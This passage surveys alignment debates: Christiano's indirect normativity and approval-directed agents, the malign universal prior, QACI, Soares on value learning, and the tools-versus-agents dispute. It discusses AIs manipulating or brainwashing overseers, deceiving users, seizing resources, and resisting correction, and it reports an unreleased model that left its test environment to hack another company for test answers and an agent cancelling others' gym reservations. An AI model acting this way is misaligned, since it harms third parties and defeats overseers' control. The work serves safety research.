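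A defender replied that engineers could avoid emulating a brain by giving the AI a long string of data that a person had produced and asking for the most likely program behind it. Separating the person from the rest of the world would be difficult, but the defender expected clever tricks to solve this, and offered to switch to the direct approach as soon as Porter had a workable one. Porter was right that the definition contains no information about what people value. That would be a strong reason to drop it if there were another way to get the information, but Porter's alternative was work across several disciplines that might take a generation. Christiano remained willing to delegate, and in *Indirect decision theory* he was not convinced that people had to settle even the theory of rational choice before handing it to an AI.

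Wei Dai, a cryptographer, raised the most damaging objection, doubting that a real AI could learn anything useful about U. Dai imagined replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short string that is calculated from the data and that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition of H would then begin with a brute-force search for the data behind the hash. An unlimited computer would still recover the data and arrive at the same U. People could still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but an AI with only the formal definition could not conclude this, because it could not break the hash.

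Christiano replied that the AI could notice how well people predict one another, and then borrow their methods or ask them. Dai answered that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could reason as humans do. He added that asking would not help, because the programmers did not know how to define "torture" formally and so could not answer a formal question about it. Dai had no strong argument that an AI would fail with the original data, but he thought it was unlikely to succeed with the computing power it would have at the start. Almost ten years later, Dai asked Christiano what had been wrong with the 2012 version, and Christiano gave this objection first.

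Another worry was that, before the AI had worked out much about U, it might gather computers and energy for the calculation and have no reason yet to spare the people in its way. One reader replied that an AI able to see that it should take over the world could also see that it should do so without destroying the world. This reader thought the AI was more likely to fail to do anything.

The AI might also influence the simulated people. One commenter described the arrangement as a trade, in which the AI controls our world but cares only about the number, while the simulated people control the number but care about our world. The AI could try to get better terms. If the simulated people predict how it would respond to each goal they might give it, it can gain by being the kind of AI that leads them to choose an easy one. The commenter who raised this problem soon called it a strong argument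 against indirect normativity in general.

Another participant suggested that the simulated people should take no input from the AI and avoid simulating it, at least at first. Christiano expected them to let the AI influence them once they were powerful enough, "because this is how you control it". But the simulated people can motivate the AI only if its decisions affect their output, and an AI that affects their output may be able to manipulate them. They would have to understand decision theory well enough to allow this influence while preventing manipulation.

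Several readers doubted that a person would remain trustworthy in such an environment. Christiano had illustrated the idea with someone who spends a hundred years on a moral question. A reader objected that a person locked in a box to decide whether to cure "Brad" of cancer might become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by creating a pleasant environment and some company. The reader answered that someone with complete control over their surroundings might create an attractive companion, start wireheading and put off the work indefinitely. Another reader thought that organising a society of simulated people without letting anyone's values drift was far too hard for one person.

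Christiano himself pointed out that the simulated person would soon realise they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. The person might also crash the computer by starting a program that never stops. Christiano suggested a safety net that would let them run anything that takes less than, say, a million years, but they would eventually need longer calculations than any fixed limit allows. Another objection was that no moral person would simulate a world like Earth in full, because it would contain real suffering. This is a problem for the proposal because the people inside the simulation might have to simulate our world to judge what the AI does there.

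One commenter asked what would happen if people's real values were largely selfish. The simulated people would eventually discover this, and could then tell the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans who had built it. The commenter thought that any definition of values through idealised people would have trouble with selfishness, because "what is good for me" means something different for the copy than for the original. The problem came up again in a later version of the proposal.

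### The objection that nobody would describe

In 2013 cousin_it announced a new argument against the proposal, called it X, and declined to explain it. X drew on "basilisks", ideas said to endanger people who think about them. The term referred to a 2010 post by a LessWrong user named Roko about a future AI that would punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky had deleted that post and banned the subject from the site. cousin_it respected the ban, but wrote that anyone who understood both the proposal and basilisks could work out X in about five minutes. Christiano had discussed X with cousin_it and agreed that it was serious. cousin_it asked Yudkowsky to reconsider the ban, because somebody might have found X earlier if more people had understood basilisks.

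Yudkowsky answered that Christiano's approach was not on the right track anyway, and that X was very probably either harmless or something Yudkowsky had thought of years before. In a further reply, he wrote that a distant agent could use blackmail to take control of an AI that has no principled way of refusing threats, and that nobody yet knew how to specify such a refusal. He thought this problem applied to a wide range of AI designs, including ones that did not use indirect normativity, and wrote that MIRI was working on it in its workshops. He called his reasons for not mentioning the problem earlier "obvious".

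One participant doubted that this problem was fatal, arguing that the simulated researchers could notice any problem LessWrong readers could, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they understood bargaining. The AI outside the simulation might be more vulnerable, since it could lose out in bargaining before it had acted on the researchers' conclusions.

At least two other people replied that they had already thought of X. One blamed the ban for the objection reaching Christiano late. The other had assumed he already knew, so secrecy was not the only reason for the delay. Participants shared the argument in private messages, and one commented that the word "dangerous" only made them want to know the secret more. The ban prevented a public test of the argument but did not keep X from anyone who was curious, and the discussion left outsiders unable to judge whether X was as serious as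 Christiano and cousin_it believed.

### Who would the simplest model describe?

The proposal also assumes that the simplest program matching the brain data describes the person. Christiano had doubts about this assumption before he published the proposal. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) considered a person whose world is a simulation run by someone with far greater resources. The simulator could control what the person experiences, and therefore the output of a model fitted to the data.

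In 2016 he developed this into an argument that the universal prior may be "malign". The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is AIXI's rule of halving a program's weight for each extra bit. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) explains why some of those programs might contain agents with goals. A program can specify a universe with simple laws in very few bits. Simple laws can produce rich patterns, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these simple universes.

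Suppose such beings survive for an immense time and work out that somebody in another universe is making important decisions with the universal prior. They choose an easily specified place in their own universe and write a sequence there that matches all the data the decision-maker has seen so far, then continue it in whatever way serves their goals. A program that simulates their universe and reads the sequence from that place fits the data perfectly, so it counts as a hypothesis about what comes next.

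An honest program has to specify our universe and then find the relevant data within it, such as the output of one particular scanner on one particular day. Christiano thought finding the data would account for nearly all of the program's length. The beings can choose the place that takes the fewest bits to specify and concentrate on the decisions that matter most to them. If their program were 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it would get about a million times the weight.

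In the 2012 proposal, a difference of a single bit could be enough, because H is defined as the simplest match to the data. H would behave as the person did throughout the recorded data, then output whatever number suited the beings who controlled it. A perfectly obedient AI would serve those beings, and its designers would see nothing wrong in the formula.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, objects that no computer can calculate the universal prior. Beings inside a program therefore cannot use it or simulate anyone who does, and it is unclear how they could search for universes where someone uses it. This is a fair challenge to the usual presentation of the argument, but it is less helpful to a defender of Christiano's proposal. The proposal assumes that an AI can reason usefully about a calculation it could never run, and if the AI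 can do that, perhaps the beings can too.

The reading list *Malign prior arguments* includes a 2022 post by Charlie Steiner, who accepts the conclusion but thinks it is not a big deal, and a 2024 post by David Matolcsi, who treats the argument as a special case of a simpler one. Cole Wyeth had thought that reasoning with the universal prior is simply correct. On that view, if it leads to the conclusion that the reasoner may be in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, people should take that possibility seriously too, and no attack has occurred. Discussions at an agent foundations conference changed Wyeth's mind somewhat, as described in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

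A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the real problem is one of decision theory. An agent that firmly refuses to do what hostile simulators want gives them no reason to interfere, much as an agent that never pays blackmailers is a poor target. Another commenter asked where such an agent would get its understanding of the situation. If that understanding comes from the prior, the simulators may already have shaped it.

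### Later versions

Christiano came to consider half of the 2012 essay, the method of modelling a person from recorded data, mostly superseded, and wrote that it had never really been necessary. He thought the other half, the idea of defining someone's considered values by what they would actually do in a favourable environment, was more important. He also advised against using a model of a mind to specify values in detail. A rough model would be enough for an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", which an AI could follow by asking them. His proposal for approval-directed agents offered a less demanding substitute for the long reflection.

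Christiano returned to the full idea around 2021, while working on getting AI systems to report what they know. The new version replaces the isolated thinker with people living in the real world under an AI's protection. Each person decides what they want for the near future and can leave larger questions to a slightly later, better-informed person. The AI then only needs to predict ordinary people and the future, which an AI capable of seizing power should be able to do. Christiano meant this to answer the objection about hashed data. Dai replied that the chain of delegation might lead to people in some very unlikely future, which the AI would have had no reason to learn to predict.

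Christiano wanted the people in the chain to be as similar as possible to those who would really exist, but he did not think the strongest form of the plan could work. People late in the chain may realise that something in their past went badly wrong. If they report it, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so they have a selfish reason to keep quiet. He thought this problem was worse for many other ways of defining values.

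The closest successor to the 2012 definition is question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), from Orthogonal, a small research organisation. A person receives a question as a computer file, works on it for a fixed time, and saves an answer. The AI's goal is defined in terms of the answer the person would have saved if the file had contained a different question. An answer can lead to a new question for another interval, so many short sessions can add up to a long reflection. The person works in familiar surroundings each time, which reduces the risk that isolation drives them mad, and the proposal doesn't require a brain scan.

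In May 2023, Orthogonal set out a wider plan to write down a formal goal that leads to a good world when an AI pursues it, with QACI as the best candidate, and then design an AI that accepts and acts on such a goal. Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* and believed that they had filled in most of the critical details. One remaining problem is how to locate the question and answer files within a mathematical description of the universe. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* gives this "blob location problem" its own heading. An honest program in the malign-prior argument must likewise find one scanner's data in the whole of physics.

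QACI also inherits the weakness that Dai found in 2012, which is that an AI must be very capable before it can draw any practical conclusion from such a goal. One critic of such plans expected them to work only once the AI was strongly superintelligent, and wanted a method that developers could start using on weaker systems and test as those systems improved.

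## Would a machine that understands human values adopt them?

A goal defined by a long formula is of little use until an AI is clever enough to reason about it. Some people concluded that an AI that clever would also understand what its makers had meant, so perhaps they could simply tell it to be good. Others debated whether an AI that knew what people want would also be motivated by it.

### The genie that knows

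Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, objected to stories in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued in an online essay that a machine unable to tell pleasure from a compulsory drip would misunderstand most other things too, and so would never become powerful enough to force the drip on anyone.

In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who later worked on MIRI's communications, replied on LessWrong that the genie "knows, but doesn't care". Genies were a familiar image there. In the 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The device has a "regret button" and gives a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses that button. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it, which satisfies the specification.

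Bensinger accepted that a superintelligent machine would understand its makers' wishes, perhaps better than they did. But its utility function would determine its actions, and understanding a wish does not add it to that function. Bostrom compared his orthogonality thesis to an older version of this distinction, David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

Bensinger's main argument was that programmers have to write an AI's first goals while it is still weak, before they can ask the superintelligence it will become for help. They could instruct the AI to adopt good values once it understands them, but that instruction also has to be written in code, with some test for recognising good values. A faulty test would lead the AI to the wrong values, and the mature AI could keep following the test even if it understood that its makers would regret it.

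Bensinger also considered building an AI that follows the real meaning of its instructions, then telling it in English to satisfy people's preferences. He doubted that this was easier than teaching it about preferences directly, because a young AI may not understand "do what I mean", and working out what people mean may require knowing what they value.

Loosemore called all this a red herring, because in the stories he was attacking, the AI sincerely tries to make people happy. He imagined an AI that describes its intended results to its programmers' satisfaction, then one day proposes an action that violates every part of that description. He argued that any sensible design would compare plans with the description and treat a mismatch as a fault in the goal code, and that the AI would want to carry out this check because it would be part of the goal.

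A commenter replied that the AI's real goal was never the one it had described, and that its plan made sense given the real goal. Loosemore answered that this was a different scenario from the one other people had described. The commenter thought Loosemore's version skipped the difficult step of giving the machine the intended goal. Another participant doubted that anyone could program the check, since somebody has to decide which mismatches matter. A strict check would shut the AI down whenever it tried anything new, and a looser one would miss some of the actions people most wanted to prevent.

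Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, traced the stories to the assumption that an AI would be a logic engine that cannot doubt its own conclusions. He argued that a real system would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities unreliable and its searches incomplete. If its programmers objected to the dopamine drip, it would have good reason to suspect its own reasoning. Loosemore preferred designs in which many small elements settle on an answer that roughly satisfies many weak constraints at once, with motives spread through the system in the same way as knowledge. He noted that all existing general intelligences, about seven billion people, were of this kind and that none were logic engines.

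*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply on LessWrong, denies that Yudkowsky's argument depends on an AI that cannot doubt itself. The AI can believe its programmers when they call the goal a mistake and still have no motive to correct it. Humans, Loosemore's own example of a flexible mind, show how this can happen. Soares (2015) pointed out in *The Value Learning Problem* that people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

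Loosemore found a weak point in one of Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. A machine designed to maximise approval has a reason to do so, but one that may not act without approval has no opportunity, as long as its designers made that restriction cover rewiring people.

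When Loosemore posted the essay on LessWrong, most of the comments were constructive, but he noted that readers' votes had lowered his score on the site by 13 points in a couple of days.

### Wei Dai and Christiano on shared concepts

Wei Dai thought that the builders of a friendly AI also had to deal with open problems in nearly every area of philosophy. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) lists three ways to do so. The builders of a "normative" AI solve the problems themselves and code in the solutions. A "black-box metaphilosophical" AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve them, although its builders do not understand what doing philosophy involves. Christiano's simulated person is an example. The builders of a "white-box metaphilosophical" AI would have to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it. Dai believed that nobody could properly test a black-box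 design before it was superhuman, and wanted people to become smarter before they tried to build a friendly AI.

Christiano thought the list was incomplete and that the difficulty was exaggerated. He had seen no strong argument that people would need to design a single, all-powerful AI with roughly the knowledge they had then. The best reason he knew for thinking they would was the possibility of a fast takeoff, a rapid change from a world like ours to one dominated by superhuman AI, and he put its probability at under 10%. He usually imagined a transition of at least several years, during which people could experiment.

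He also thought that builders could give an AI a model of "what I would want". Ordinary people can reason about this concept, so an AI would not have to be superhuman to use it. Its builders could see whether it used the concept sensibly, as long as it was not deliberately deceptive.

Dai replied that human concepts are fuzzy and depend on how human minds work, so an AI with an alien mind was unlikely to share them closely enough. Christiano answered that nobody was proposing to specify human values directly. The AI would need concepts such as deference, intention and minimal influence, which seemed to depend less on the peculiarities of human thought. He admitted that these concepts were fragile too, but argued that a risk-averse agent that was unsure what "good" meant might choose a typical example of it instead of the extreme one that Yudkowsky expected.

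Christiano and Dai also disagreed about the burden of proof. Christiano agreed that any particular proposal would very probably fail, but said the same of any particular approach to building AI. He thought the arguments showed there might be a problem, but that anyone who was sure there would be one, in unprecedented circumstances, still had to prove it. Dai found this optimism puzzling, because only a few methods of control would suit any given type of AI.

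Dai was more worried about what would happen if one of the methods worked. People would own AIs that respected their intentions, and the less reflective owners would use them to develop new technology and still more powerful AIs. Everyone else would have to keep up, with less time to solve the philosophical problems. Christiano pointed to people's growing ability to coordinate on a large scale. Dai answered that they had not even managed nuclear disarmament, which looked far easier.

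### The sealed envelope

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a way to give a machine a reason to care about what it learns. Someone writes down a set of values and seals the paper in an envelope, and the AI's final goal is to realise whatever values the paper describes. The AI doesn't know what they are, but it can make better guesses by learning about the author. Its goal stays the same, because learning changes, in Bostrom's words, "only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Petersen (2020) argued in *Machines learning values* that such an AI would have little incentive to harm people along the way, because it would think the values in the envelope probably forbid this.

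Bensinger's genie can ignore what it learns about human values because its goal is about something else, but the AI with the envelope has to take that evidence into account because its goal refers to what the envelope contains. This AI is a value learner of the kind Dewey proposed, and the envelope's contents are the standard for judging which utility function is right.

*Superintelligence 21* gives the example of an AI whose owner sometimes calls its actions "friendly". A value learner would treat the word as evidence of what it cares about, so it would gain nothing by forcing the owner to say it. Christiano made the same point in his reply to Armstrong. One reader objected that torturing the owner until they say "friendly" also fits the pattern in the training examples. The reply was that the owner's word turns an action into a training example but does not make the action friendly. That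 is correct for an AI that already treats the word as evidence, but the training examples alone do not guarantee that an AI will learn to do so.

Petersen makes the related criticism that Bostrom's approach moves much of the difficulty into specifying the standard. Designers still have to tell the machine, in terms it can calculate with, which object is the envelope and what it means for marks on paper to describe a value.

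### Learning values from examples

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, looked at how a machine might learn such a standard in practice. MIRI announced his paper on 29 January 2015 (*New report*) as the last of six describing its research agenda. Engineers can train a system to recognise cats in a video by using labelled pictures of cats, even though nobody can write an exact rule for the task. Soares asked whether they could train a system to recognise good outcomes in the same way.

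One danger is that the examples fit more than one rule. In the tank story, the network learned to recognise the weather because the weather matched the labels as well as the tanks did. Soares described a system that learns from examples of happy people, labelled as good, and suffering people, labelled as bad. The system might treat anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness as valuable, and build cheap smiling robots.

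Suppose that only two features matter: whether a figure looks happy and whether it has a brain. If every figure in the training data has a brain, four rules fit the data perfectly, and they disagree only about figures without brains.

| Rule for a good figure | Smiling robot, no brain | Miserable-looking robot, no brain |
|---|---|---|
| Looks happy | Good | Bad |
| Looks happy and has a brain | Bad | Bad |
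| Looks happy or has no brain | Good | Good |
| Looks happy and has a brain, or neither | Bad | Good |

Testing the system on more people would not help, because all four rules would get every answer right. In the 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky had made the general point that success in training does not statistically guarantee success on cases from a different source.

It is also not enough for the system to be uncertain. Suppose it considers the four rules equally likely and values each good figure at 1. With the same resources, it can make one person happy or build 1,000 smiling robots. The robots count as good under half the rules, so they are worth 500 on average, while the happy person is worth 1. If the system first asks whether smiling robots are good, it has an even chance of learning that they are and building them, or learning that they aren't and helping the person.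 That is worth 500.5 on average. Asking therefore adds only 0.5, a thousandth of the robots' expected value. If the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain, the system will build the robots without asking.

Soares wanted a system that could notice when its data give little information about a feature, and ask its operators about it. With 20 yes-or-no features there are over a million kinds of figure, and every kind missing from the data doubles the number of rules that fit. The system therefore has to know which questions are worth asking. Soares imagined one that spends a week asking about wind patterns and the next asking about differences in elevation, and asks about brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

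Arbital, a website that explains such ideas, compares the problem to existing methods in which a program learns a category by asking about as few cases as possible. It was not obvious that those methods would solve the problem. Taylor et al. (2016) listed it first among eight topics for MIRI's machine learning research.

When Soares posted the paper on LessWrong, Kaj Sotala, another researcher interested in value learning, pointed out that this was a classic question in research on how people learn concepts. Sotala quoted a 2011 review by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, which describes how a child who sees three different horses and hears the word "horse" applies it to all horses and nothing else. The child could have concluded that the word means all animals, or all horses except Clydesdales.

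Tenenbaum and colleagues explained this with probabilities. If the examples are a random sample from the category, the chance of drawing any particular three falls with the cube of the category's size. If there were ten times as many animals as horses, three horses would favour "horses" over "animals" by about 1,000 to 1. The child can dismiss "all horses except Clydesdales" because common words rarely have such meanings.

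The same reasoning would favour "looks happy and has a brain" over "looks happy", because every good example had a brain. This reasoning works only if smiling things without brains, such as dolls, are common enough that a random sample would probably have included some. The system's idea of a natural category also has to resemble ours, and Dai doubted that it would.

Soares added references to Tenenbaum's review and to Sotala's own paper. One reader was relieved to find that MIRI knew of this research. Another had asked whether the paper covered existing work on preference learning. Soares answered "not really", because little of it seemed relevant to highly advanced systems that had to learn all of human values. A critic found an example of relevant work after searching for a minute and thought the paper should have assessed that literature.

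### New theories and pliable operators

A label can also lose its meaning when the system changes its model of the world. Soares imagined programmers who want an AI to produce diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds these atoms in the AI's model. The AI then adopts a better theory in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms, so every outcome looks equally worthless under the new theory. The AI therefore acts on the tiny remaining chance that carbon atoms exist somewhere as basic objects.

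Soares called this the ontology identification problem. The AI might solve it by using its new theory to work out what the programmers had been labelling, but he thought formalising this approach would require new ideas.

An AI with a good model of people may already have enough information to tell that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore considered a "do what I mean" design, which would connect the AI's knowledge of people to its motives. Its builders would mark part of the AI's model as the operator, write rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and have the AI rate outcomes by those preferences.

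But the preferences have to be about the world, not only about what the operator sees. Suppose the operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or abandon them somewhere dangerous and spend what this saves on the operator. If it reports that the friend is safe either way, an operator who believes the report may be happier if the AI abandons the friend.

The AI could also score well by making the operator easier to please. Its builders cannot simply forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks has some influence. If the operator doesn't know what they want, the AI might look for moral arguments to settle the matter. The most persuasive argument a superintelligence can find may be invalid, and an operator who has heard it may no longer judge it reliably.

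In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) asked what a value-learning system should extract. Economists infer preferences from choices, but choices can mislead. In one experiment, children received the treats on whichever tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds who understood this often still pointed at the tray with five treats and got the tray with two. Someone who looked only at their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

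A list of preferences also gives no guidance when circumstances change. American law once held that landowners controlled everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change did landowners little harm and made air travel possible, but one has to know why people valued owning land to see that.

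Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person was rewarded, and that the person comes to value for their own sake. The good or bad feelings attached to a concept might record how much the person values it. He offered this as a preliminary definition. He focused on what people like rather than what they crave, partly because of an intuition that liking matters more. With this definition, a machine would know what to look for in people, but it would still need a reason to act on what it found.

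### Language models as a test

By 2023 language models could discuss everyday moral questions sensibly. That October Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, argued on LessWrong that this undercut part of MIRI's old case and should have made MIRI more optimistic. According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard to obtain any usable function that judges outcomes roughly as people do, and developers could now get one by asking GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for its judgments. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

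Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a powerful AI to understand what people value, and that the hard part was making it want the same things. Yudkowsky compared the models' understanding to good ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, useful parts that would not solve the main problem.

The earlier writings give each side some support. Bensinger had written in 2013 that the machine would understand, and Soares made the same point using contraception as an example. But much of Soares's 2015 paper is about specifying what people value, including the smiling robots and the questions the system would not think to ask. GPT-4 could easily explain why brains matter more than breezes. Dai's doubt that an AI would share human concepts also looks mistaken for ordinary cases, though nobody knows how reliable the models' judgments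 would be in the strange cases that a powerful optimiser might seek out. So a problem that MIRI had listed as open became easier, though MIRI considered a different problem decisive.

One critic of Bensinger's essay objected that it assumes a hand-written utility function, which language models do not have. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made the case without that assumption in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust a model's many parameters until it behaves well in training, but they do not choose the motives that result, a problem researchers call inner misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares compared this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, though people also enjoy sweeteners with almost no energy. The analogy shows how training can produce the wrong motive. It is weaker evidence about how often this will happen, because developers, unlike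 evolution, can check the results and change the training.

Some recent systems have behaved rather like genies. Schneier's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that left its isolated test environment and hacked into another company to steal the answers to a test. Another AI agent got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) proposed a measure of how far an AI departs from what its user meant, because the major benchmarks measure only what it can do. These incidents do not show whether the systems knew people would object.

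## Approval-directed agents

In the genie stories, a machine pursues a goal by acting in the world. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why anyone should expect advanced AI to work that way. Two years later Christiano proposed a machine that would act, but choose each action by predicting what a person would think of it.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The score doesn't depend on whether the user follows the route, so tricking the user would not improve it.

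*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post that reprints this part of his criticism, describes AI programs as working in two steps. The program first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An "agent" then carries out the action, whereas a "tool" explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software and so could choose to build the tool. *Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans. A tool would show its user both the plan to kill everyone and the plan to cure all diseases.

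Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. He argued that a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting them, and that a tool that improved its own code could stop after a set number of rounds. Some people might build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought that people who ignored ordinary caution would probably ignore the Singularity Institute's theories too. He complained that the Institute's writings assumed that advanced AI would have goals. Omohundro's paper on AI drives even made having goals part of the definition of AI.

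Yudkowsky replied that explaining a plan to a user was much harder than it sounded. If an AI recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to check even that the protein would fold as predicted. Its designers might then have it prefer plans whose results the user can predict accurately. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that the patient will soon die whatever they do. The patient despairs and takes their own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the designers instead reward good results and ignore accuracy, the AI has a reason to tell the user anything that brings those results about.

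The example is relevant when a plan is too complicated to show in full and the program has to choose what to leave out. It does not apply to a program that displays a route on a map, because that program does not choose its words by their effect on the reader.

Yudkowsky also denied that the Institute had been negligent. Well-known AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of tools as the obvious answer, and a lot of software already acted without asking, such as trading programs that place orders within microseconds. Karnofsky later wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology whose details nobody knew, and that he saw no clear way to settle the matter.

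Other readers thought that people would turn tools into agents because agents are faster and need less attention. This objection has held up well. After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, one commenter looked back on the dispute and called the line between tools and agents "very slippery". Agency seemed to appear in capable systems without anyone having to engineer it.

### Hugh and Arthur

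Christiano expected people to want machines that act for them, but doubted that such machines needed goals. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), he described an AI, Arthur, and its overseer, Hugh, the person whose judgments direct it. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

A goal-directed chess program looks for moves that will win the game, whereas Arthur, an approval-directed agent, looks for moves that Hugh, its human overseer, would think are good. These may not be the winning moves. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

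Hugh might therefore wonder why he shouldn't make the decisions himself. Christiano answered that the ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts them, so Hugh can oversee many such agents while relaxing. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on each decision than the real Hugh could, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The imagined Hugh can even rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions each second and the imagined Hugh considers every one in depth, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

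One reader asked how Arthur would differ from a digital copy of Hugh. The reply was that Arthur only has to predict Hugh's approval as well as it can, so engineers could build a crude version with existing methods. Arthur could also help Hugh decide what to approve, which a simple copy would not do.

Christiano claimed that approval-directed agents had several advantages over agents with fixed goals. One was that designers would lock in very little. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal, or a bad rule for handling tiny probabilities, might keep it forever. An approval-directed agent would change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if its current overseer approved of the change.

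He also expected the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and somebody soon notices. Unlike an AI with a slightly wrong goal, Arthur has no reason to hide the mistake unless Hugh approves of hiding things.

Finally, the overseer and the agent could become more capable together. Judging outcomes may require an overseer who can evaluate the whole future of the universe, but a simple approval-directed agent needs only a simple overseer. Arthur can then help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, an idea Christiano later developed as iterated amplification.

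About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano illustrated how much less an overseer has to know to judge actions than to judge outcomes. In his example, an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer would have to find out where the diamond is to judge the outcome, but only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think, to judge the choice. That might take only a few hours at a desk, so Hugh, the overseer, would not need the strange, very long reflection in Christiano's 2012 definition of values.

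The same post argues that approval-direction makes an AI corrigible almost automatically. An AI that could learn more about its user's values by taking the user's brain apart wouldn't do it, because it can easily predict that the user would disapprove. If the user tells it to shut down and would approve of it doing so, it shuts down even if it thinks it could be more useful by continuing. Christiano acknowledged that this doesn't explain the AI's own self-doubt, because it passes the question to the overseer.

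### How Hugh should rate a risky bridge

The design depends on how Hugh gives his ratings. Christiano illustrated this with a bridge that might collapse. Arthur can drive across it or take a slow detour. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance of collapse and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge is safe.

If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is better in hindsight and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99. The detour is better only if the bridge would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.01. Arthur drives across, however many people are in the car, because a fatal crash and a wasted half hour both get a rating of 0.

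Hugh can avoid this by making the ratings reflect the stakes. Say he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for the detour, whether or not it was necessary. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour, as it will whenever Hugh deducts less than 0.01 for the delay. Hugh could also give 1 to the action that is best given what Arthur knows, which is the detour if a 1% risk of death is too high, and 0 to the other.

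| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour | What Arthur does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in hindsight | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
| According to the stakes | 0.99 | 0.995 | Takes the detour |
| Best action given what Arthur knows | 0 | 1 | Takes the detour |

Christiano thought Hugh should probably combine the second and third methods, which is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking. He also wanted Hugh to reward Arthur for consulting the real Hugh when the stakes are high. Under the hindsight method, Arthur would never ask about the bridge, because asking takes time and, in hindsight, crossing or taking the detour at once would always have been better.

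### Optimising for approval

Readers objected that taking the highest-rated action is a form of optimisation, which the proposal was supposed to avoid. One reader imagined simulating Hugh in a box with a dial and showing him every action Arthur could take. The reader argued that a thorough search would find an action that brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up.

The reply was that reading the description would harm Hugh, but the action itself need not be harmful. Hugh should also be smarter than whatever process generates the proposals, though a long enough search would still find some that he misjudges. Christiano acknowledged the problem for versions in which real people rate proposed actions. A capable system would propose actions whose descriptions distort people's judgment, and he noted that some safety researchers considered this a "deal-breaker".

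Christiano preferred to extend approval to Arthur's thinking. Arthur would carry out each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh would not approve of a search for ways to fool him. Christiano gave the same answer to the worry that goals would reappear inside Arthur because it has to decide what to calculate in order to predict Hugh well. One sceptic replied that Hugh would make his mistakes in judging Arthur's reasoning instead of its actions.

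The remedy also can't cover every step of the computation, because a computer has to do some computing just to work out what Hugh would say. At the lowest level, Arthur would follow fixed instructions and simple rules that someone had chosen because they lead to approved behaviour. Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs are built on such rules too. He still thought the most important question to follow up was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goals inside it.

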